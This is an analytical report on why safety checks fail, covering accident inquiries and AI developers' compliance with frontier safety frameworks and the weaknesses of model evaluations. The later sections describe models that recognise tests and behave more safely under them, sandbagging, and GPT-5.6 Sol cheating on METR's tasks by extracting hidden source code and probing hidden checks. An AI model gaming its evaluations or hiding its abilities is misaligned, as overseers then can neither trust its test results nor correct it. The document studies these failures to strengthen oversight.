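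Checks are also less likely to find problems when nobody wants to hear about them. The Australian officials treated their programme's start date of 1 July 2009 as fixed. At NASA, an engineer who called foam a threat in January 2003 would have contradicted a review that had accepted it one mission earlier and had involved many of the same people.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), examined the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had written it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *The Nimrod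 Review* concluded that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

*The Nimrod Review* traced the safety case's failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case started from that conclusion and treated the document largely as paperwork. Rae and Alexander point out that organizations commonly write safety cases for equipment already in service, when discovering a serious problem would be expensive and embarrassing. A later chapter of the review recounts that the ministry's logistics organization was under pressure to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, which distracted people from airworthiness.

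It is debatable whether the method or its users failed. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as writing that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. On that view, people carried out a good procedure badly. But BAE Systems, the ministry and an independent adviser were all involved in producing this safety case, and it was still accepted as one. As in the apple example, the diagnosis depends on how the rule is written. The three parties complied with "produce a safety case" but not with "identify the aircraft's serious hazards".

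Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases" instead. Rae and Alexander think a new name for a common practice would cause confusion, but they agree that people who set out to demonstrate safety make different choices from people who set out to find danger.

### Blind tests and broken rules

The table sorts Rae and Alexander's cases into the two kinds of decoupling based on what the inquiries found. Rae and Alexander did not classify them this way themselves.

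| Activity | Did people follow the procedure? | Kind of decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Nail test and CT scans of the 787 battery | Apparently | Means-ends |
| Boeing's safety assessment | Mostly, but they left out justifications called for in guidance Boeing said it had used | Mostly means-ends |
| Risk assessment of the blowout preventer | Apparently | Means-ends |
| Home insulation risk register | Yes, if the task was to hold workshops and write a register | Means-ends |
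| Damage estimate with Crater | No, they used the tool outside its validated range and overrode the result | Some of each |
| Negative pressure tests | No, a rise in pressure should have meant failure | Closer to policy-practice |

The pressure test detected the problem, so these procedures were not all useless. It might have saved the rig if the crew had applied its pass criterion. A firmer rule would probably have helped, such as letting someone without a stake in the result decide whether the well had passed. A firmer rule would not have helped GS Yuasa, whose engineers could have repeated their nail test faithfully under the same mild conditions and learned little more.

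The rig's crew used their discretion to explain away a failed test, which complicates Wijen's case for giving people discretion. But another check was skipped because people followed a rule. Specialists were on board to run a cement bond log, another way of testing the cement, but they flew back to shore without running it because a decision tree indicated that the pressure tests were enough. Rae and Alexander thought the tree was too generic to take account of local conditions.

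### Hindsight and selection

Evidence from inquiries has weaknesses that more inquiries would not fix. Investigators know the outcome, so a warning that was one of hundreds at the time may look obvious to them. Witnesses also reinterpret what they once believed. Rae and Alexander therefore rely mainly on what people did, and assume that those people acted reasonably on their beliefs. They need this assumption because the same actions could come from a reasonable person with a false belief or a negligent person with a true one. But it means their study cannot show that the people involved acted in good faith. They also accept the causal claims in the accident reports at face value.

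Selection is a bigger problem for estimating how common probative blindness is. Rae and Alexander chose four accidents whose published accounts already treated beliefs about safety as an important factor. A test that detects a fault in time normally prevents the accident, so there is no inquiry. If 1,000 of 10,000 test programmes were blind, and accidents followed 1% of the blind programmes and 0.1% of the others, investigators would examine 19 accidents and find a blind programme behind 10 of them. More than half of the inquiries would report blindness, although only a tenth of the programmes were blind.

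The same caution applies to an earlier estimate by Barton and Rae, cited by Rae and Alexander, that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that a safety activity could reasonably have been expected to identify. This is a share of accidents, so it doesn't directly measure the share of safety activities that fail. The seven conditions are also uncertain as causes. Rae and Alexander believe that these conditions prevail in many, perhaps most, organizations that work with safety-critical systems, and the great majority of those organizations may never have a disaster. They offer their causal claims only as "cautious hypotheses".

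Some of the evidence depends much less on hindsight. When the NTSB and the Japanese investigators drove nails into 787 batteries, they showed that thermal runaway could spread under conditions the aircraft might encounter. GS Yuasa could have run the same experiments in 2006 without knowing that any battery would catch fire.

To study organizations that have not had an accident, Rae and Alexander propose asking how often a safety activity leads to a significant change in a design or operation. A low rate might only mean that the designs were already good, so researchers would also need to include some designs with known faults.

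## Compliance records: do AI developers do what their frameworks say?

The simplest way for an evaluation gate to fail is for the developer to skip it. Companies publish their promises and a good deal about their models, and several groups have compared the two. However, no outsider has watched developers at work the way observers watched surgical teams in Colorado.

### The White House commitments

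In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report what their models can and cannot do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before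 the cut-off, scored 13%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is not the same as a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored badly on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. (The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and its results section as 22.9%. The scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

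High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

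All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. OpenAI scored a point for this but not for reporting limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the commitment. Companies may therefore comply mostly where it suits them. If so, an average score is a poor guide to how well they keep the promises they find burdensome.

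### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and METR counts four more that joined later. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to change their approach if they make their reasons public.

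The frameworks were due in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the 16 original signatories that month and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. The grades also reflect how good the policies were, so the count of ten is a closer measure of compliance. The group found risk thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

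Some companies published their frameworks late. xAI released a draft made up largely of placeholders in February and a fuller version in August, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's work. Other companies published no framework at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six such signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. These two still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

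Promising a framework and never writing one is a clear case of policy-practice decoupling. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published theirs, so the more important questions for them are what the frameworks require and whether the companies follow them.

### What the frameworks require

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organization, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and supervises the whole process, with each area weighted equally. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI's framework with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's framework came last with 8%. A company that adopted its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%.

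No company scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it would accept. Many referred to "severe" or "acceptable" risk without giving any way to measure it. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider", which let a company comply with its framework whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues scored such phrases lower than firm promises.

The assessment scores what companies' documents contain, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework describes a process, without judging how good the process is. A company would get credit for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. The scores therefore measure neither compliance (*c*) nor the effect of complying (*e*). They are more useful as a guide to how much a company would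 have to do to comply.

The companies with the most ambitious frameworks may not be the most careful. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was outside the five that lead in model capabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that such companies feel less pressure to do what they write. G42, which ranked third, had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as the assessment discloses.

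The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, publishes an index of AI companies that covers much more than whether they keep their own rules. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The indicators include benchmark results, military contracts, and whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

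| Company | White House promises with public evidence (2024) | Framework text (2025) | Safety index (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |

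Wang and colleagues compared the companies' conduct with their loosely worded promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared the promises with the practices of older industries. A company that keeps promises requiring little can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second, so the drop from the first column to the second does not mean that the companies became less reliable.

More than 100 experts from 30 countries helped guide the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to Gallagher's summary, 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain and outsiders have done little to assess compliance. Both *c* and *e* are therefore largely unknown.

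### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Individual disputes give more detail than scores. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed at its High threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. According to the complaint, the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI had not put them in place. California's Senate Bill 53 had taken effect in January, so violating the framework could now also be illegal.

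OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company has no definitive test for that ability. It concluded that the model lacked it based on stand-in tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

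Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained its reading, which may have been sincere but was also convenient for the company, in the safety report it published with the model.

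If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI did not follow it, which is policy-practice decoupling. If OpenAI reads it correctly, the company followed its rule, but the rule depends on something the company cannot reliably measure. A model with undetected autonomy would then be released without the extra safeguards even though OpenAI had followed the framework, which would be means-ends decoupling.

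The Safety Advisory Group is hardly independent, because it is part of OpenAI and the framework allows the company's leaders to decide without it. No outside body could settle the matter before the release. Still, the Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report because OpenAI had published both.

### Deep Think and Grok

The other disputes are also about what a rule covers. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also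 done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible but unproven, since a company can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer. The inference may not matter much, because a jump of 53 points looks like a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. Outsiders have only Google's word that it did the further evaluations before launch. If it did, it may have complied in full, because the passage Gallagher quotes concerns evaluating a model, not publishing the results.

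Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version of the framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

According to Gallagher, the final version did bar xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

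Even so, xAI may not have broken a rule. METR quotes the framework as setting out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Under that wording, a company can ignore its own threshold and remain compliant, which is presumably why the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the rate of lying. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions, the typical chance error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49% could easily have a true rate of lying slightly above half. Even if the score is exact, xAI can satisfy this limit with a model that lies in almost half its answers.

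These cases come mostly from one watchdog that is a party to the disputes, and they do not provide a rate of compliance. Suppose a framework imposes ten duties on each of ten releases, and outsiders can check two duties per release. If they find three breaches in their 20 checks, the observed compliance rate is 85%, but the true rate across all 100 duties could be anywhere from 17% to 97%.

### Changing the rule before it binds

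A company that expects to break a rule can change the rule instead. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold and the matching safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that requirement. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

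Gallagher reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

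Karnofsky's point resembles Wijen's argument that strictness can weaken a rule, but here the weakening happens when people interpret the test. If an alarm would make a company lose its business, those people have a strong reason to explain the alarm away, much as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did.

An invented example shows when dropping the pledge would help. Suppose that with a binding pledge, reviewers acknowledge 40% of the dangerous models they see, and the pause prevents all the harm from those models. Without the pledge, they acknowledge 80%, and the company adds safeguards instead of pausing. Dropping the pledge then reduces harm only if the safeguards prevent more than half of the harm from the acknowledged models. If they prevent 30% of it, the share of total harm prevented falls from 40% to 24%. The case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on how the company responds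 to the test results as well as on how honest they are.

Kaplan's explanation is partly about cost, but it can also be read as a claim about *e*. If one company pauses and its competitors release equally dangerous models, the pause may prevent very little harm. But Anthropic could have made that argument when it first made the pledge, and the critics had expected it to prevail. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

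One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. These changes count against Haack and Schoeneborn's hope that a public promise will trap managers into keeping it. Anthropic changed its policy even though critics accused it of going back on its word.

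The perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell predicted for procedures of unproven value explains only part of this. Some recent revisions look like such reform, or like ordinary learning. Google DeepMind, for instance, has extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But revision for its own sake should sometimes strengthen a pause pledge and sometimes weaken it, and at these four companies the pledge became weaker each time. What a company would lose by pausing explains that pattern better than uncertainty about whether pausing works.

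Changing a rule before breaking it can keep policy-practice decoupling out of the records. Suppose a company has 20 rules and is about to break two of them. Deleting those two raises its compliance from 90% to 100%, although its models haven't changed. The company has stopped doing what it promised under the old policy, but it complies fully with the new one, so any harm that follows will look like means-ends decoupling. A fair assessment has to say which version of the policy it uses and why.

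The Seoul text permits revisions if companies publish their reasons, and Anthropic has published its reasons. A pause that depends on competitors is harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risk exceeds the thresholds, because the pledge, as Freshfields describes it, has no exception for competition.

### What risk reports let a reader check

A risk report sets out a developer's evidence that the danger from its models is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Anthropic's current framework for including outside reviews of its risk reports and of its procedural compliance. These reviews could supply what the scoring studies lack, but their value depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see.

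In the earlier version 2.2, Anthropic promised a third-party compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could establish that the company had run its tests and sent the results to the right people but, like the auditor in the pump example, was not responsible for judging whether the tests could detect a dangerous model.

A reader of a published report can check whether it appeared on time, whether it covers the tests named in the framework, and whether its conclusions follow from the results it gives. She can't tell whether the developer left out an unfavourable result, or how hard its staff tried to draw out the model's abilities. A developer's account of its own tests is more detailed than the Ontario hospitals' reports of checklist use, but both are self-reports.

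Outside testers could fill some of these gaps, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. The reviewers also found that no company had run trials with human participants to measure how much the flagship models in the index help people do harm. Anthropic had run such trials on another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Omitting these trials is a breach only if the company's framework requires them.

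Disclosure can also make a company look worse than its competitors. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of a model relates to its own internal use, and it admitted that outsiders finished testing "only" after a period of broad internal use. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but they published nothing about it that anyone could criticize.

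The companies' internal checks are also hard to see from outside. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, contain nothing about internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for mentioning that its internal auditors cover the framework, though it is unclear whether they examine the risks or only the paperwork. G42 promises a yearly external audit, but its purpose is to verify compliance with the framework.

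### Fines, lawsuits and who writes the standard

Laws could improve the evidence on compliance, since a government can demand records that a watchdog cannot. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance and lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code asks for "measurable" risk tiers, a standard most frameworks do not yet meet.

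Gallagher points out that the American laws leave verification to the companies. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. The $1 million fine is also small. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote, so the company took in that amount roughly every 26 minutes. A finding of guilt might harm a company's reputation more than the fine would harm its finances.

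The legal actions on record are allegations. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that it had used deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings. In August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its models' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face and said that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) reports a coalition of 15 states. Their letter mentions consumer-protection and privacy laws, and a court could decide a case under those laws without considering whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework.

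Enforcement may also encourage thinner rules, because a company that can be fined for breaking its safety plan has a reason to write an easy one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the duty under Senate Bill 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so the law does not explain why Anthropic later dropped the pause from it.

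Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance document. She therefore wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as an independent board does for company accounts in the United States. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's open-ended approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to fix the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write them. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a compromise in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Those bodies would still need to know which tests can detect a dangerous model.

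## Experiments on evaluations: can the test detect the danger?

A developer that tests every model before release and obeys every result has an evaluation gate with full compliance. How much protection the gate gives then depends on what a pass reveals about the model. (A model passes if the test raises no alarm.)

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that the test raises a false alarm for one in ten of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. A test with 90% sensitivity misses 10 of these and passes 810 of the 900 harmless models, so 10 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous, or about 1.2%. In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

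chance of danger after a pass = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 30% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the test raises the alarm equally often for dangerous and harmless models, so neither result changes the 10% chance the developer started with. The developer could run this test on every model for years and obey every result without learning anything about which models are dangerous. The gate might still look strict because it would stop one model in ten.

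More tests help only if they miss different dangerous models. If five independent tests each detect 30% of dangerous models, a dangerous model has about a 17% chance of passing all five, and a model that passes all five has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. But if the five tests always agree, passing all five is no more evidence of safety than passing one, and the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 8%.

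To measure a test's sensitivity directly, a researcher would need models she already knows are dangerous, like a pump with a known fault. Most experiments instead study conditions that should make a test less sensitive.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make many tests fail together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

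Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognize it and none of those that do. If dangerous models recognize it two times out of three, the test's sensitivity falls from 90% to 30%. This drop occurs only if models both recognize the test and behave differently because of it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied both steps in 37 open-weight models. They first asked the models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Some of the models' success came only from recognizing a format. On prompts whose format didn't give away their purpose, the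 best score fell to 0.622, and one model fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

They then gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models behaved well only under observation, telling them the situation was real should have increased compliance. The claim may not have been convincing, though, since a tester could easily write the same sentence. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction differed significantly from the plain request. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters.

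In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) submitted each of 55 harmful requests 500 times to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, then sorted the answers by what the model had written in its reasoning about being tested.

| What the model's reasoning said | Share of answers that refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its capabilities | 42.6% |
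| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |
| All answers | 44.7% |

The overall figure would overstate the model's refusal rate in real use by 10 percentage points if the model never suspected a test there and suspicion caused the extra refusals. But a blatantly harmful request might cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took answers that showed no suspicion, inserted a sentence about being tested into the reasoning, and let the model continue. In their main comparison, a sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse produced 21.9 percentage points more refusals than one about testing its ability to follow instructions. So the kind of test a model believes it faces can change what it does. The comparison doesn't show how the model would behave if it suspected nothing, and the 55 requests were ones that had made this model especially suspicious.

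Other evidence supports this. Bharadwaj summarizes research in which the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card (model card) for the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more.

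Discounting only the tests that a model mentions in its reasoning is not a reliable solution, because the lack of a mention is poor evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, more often when a task looked like a test. They then repeatedly resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The models still used type hints more often in tests than in ordinary use, by 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such habits arise by themselves.

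Awareness of being tested can therefore change a model's behaviour, usually in ways that make it look safer. The size of the change varies so much between models and prompts that nobody could use these experiments to correct a developer's test results.

### Abilities that a test leaves unused

A test can also miss a danger because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Much depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Anthropic reports in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test of AI research ability. If the threshold for danger on such a test were 50 points, a model that scored 30 with the standard scaffold would be judged safe, even though it could score over 60 with a better one.

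Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often outperformed novices assisted by the same kind of models. A trial with novices may therefore measure their skill with AI as much as the model's capability, and a user with a year's practice could get more help from the model than the trial suggests.

Developers can reduce this problem by trying harder to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without safety training so that they would not refuse, and based its assessment on the highest score any version achieved. Extra effort is less reliable when a model underperforms on purpose, which is usually called sandbagging, because the model could also underperform with a better scaffold.

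A misaligned model might also interfere with the test. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. The company found no sign of dangerous goals in the model and did not think this use of the model posed a significant risk, but it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

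In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR uses software tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on them more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of checks.

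| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Part of the difficulty is a lack of long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

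None of the three treatments is clearly right. An attempt in which a model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Finding a way into hidden code also takes skill, and for some dangers that skill matters more than the ability to find the intended solution.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable when a measurement fails, but it would work badly for the first model to break the trend, which is the most important one to catch. The time horizon measurement had little influence on the verdict, so it came close to what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness, except that METR openly said the number was unreliable.

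METR took some comfort from the cheating because OpenAI had detected and reported several incidents of bad behaviour, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought that a traditional test before deployment could not settle whether they had, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

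OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result, but it also says that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Rule-out tests that no longer rule anything out

Some evaluation gates use a task that is easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't do the easy task, it presumably can't do the dangerous one either, so the developer can rule the danger out. Such a test should miss very few dangerous models but raise many false alarms. As models improve, even harmless ones learn to do the easy task, and eventually the test raises an alarm for every model. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are then both 100%, so the developer learns as little from an alarm as from a pass in the bottom row of the first table.

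By February 2026, some of Anthropic's tests had become less useful for measuring its models' capabilities. One of the company's capability thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The company could easily rule out this ability in models that scored below a certain level on its tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached that level. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold, the model solved nearly all the problems in the Cybench benchmark at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

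For the research threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR, whose *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in tooling, and the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

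Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard, but noted that following up only with the worried employees could bias the result. A similar check on the other 11 might have found misunderstandings in the opposite direction.

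METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's risk report was not enough to establish the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation. The evidence from public use could not have informed a decision about whether to release the model, because it exists only after release.

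Anthropic still relies on a comparison with its own staff. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company says the model does not cross the research threshold because it is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. That may well be right, but the comparison is closer to a risk review than to a test. Its sensitivity depends on what the staff notice and how candid they are, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

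Biology tests have a similar problem. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark used by major AI companies, tests how well AI agents carry out computer tasks in biology. It reports that leading models already match or exceed human experts. If the benchmark's danger threshold were expert performance, every leading model would now reach it, including any that could not help a novice make a weapon.

### Novices in the laboratory

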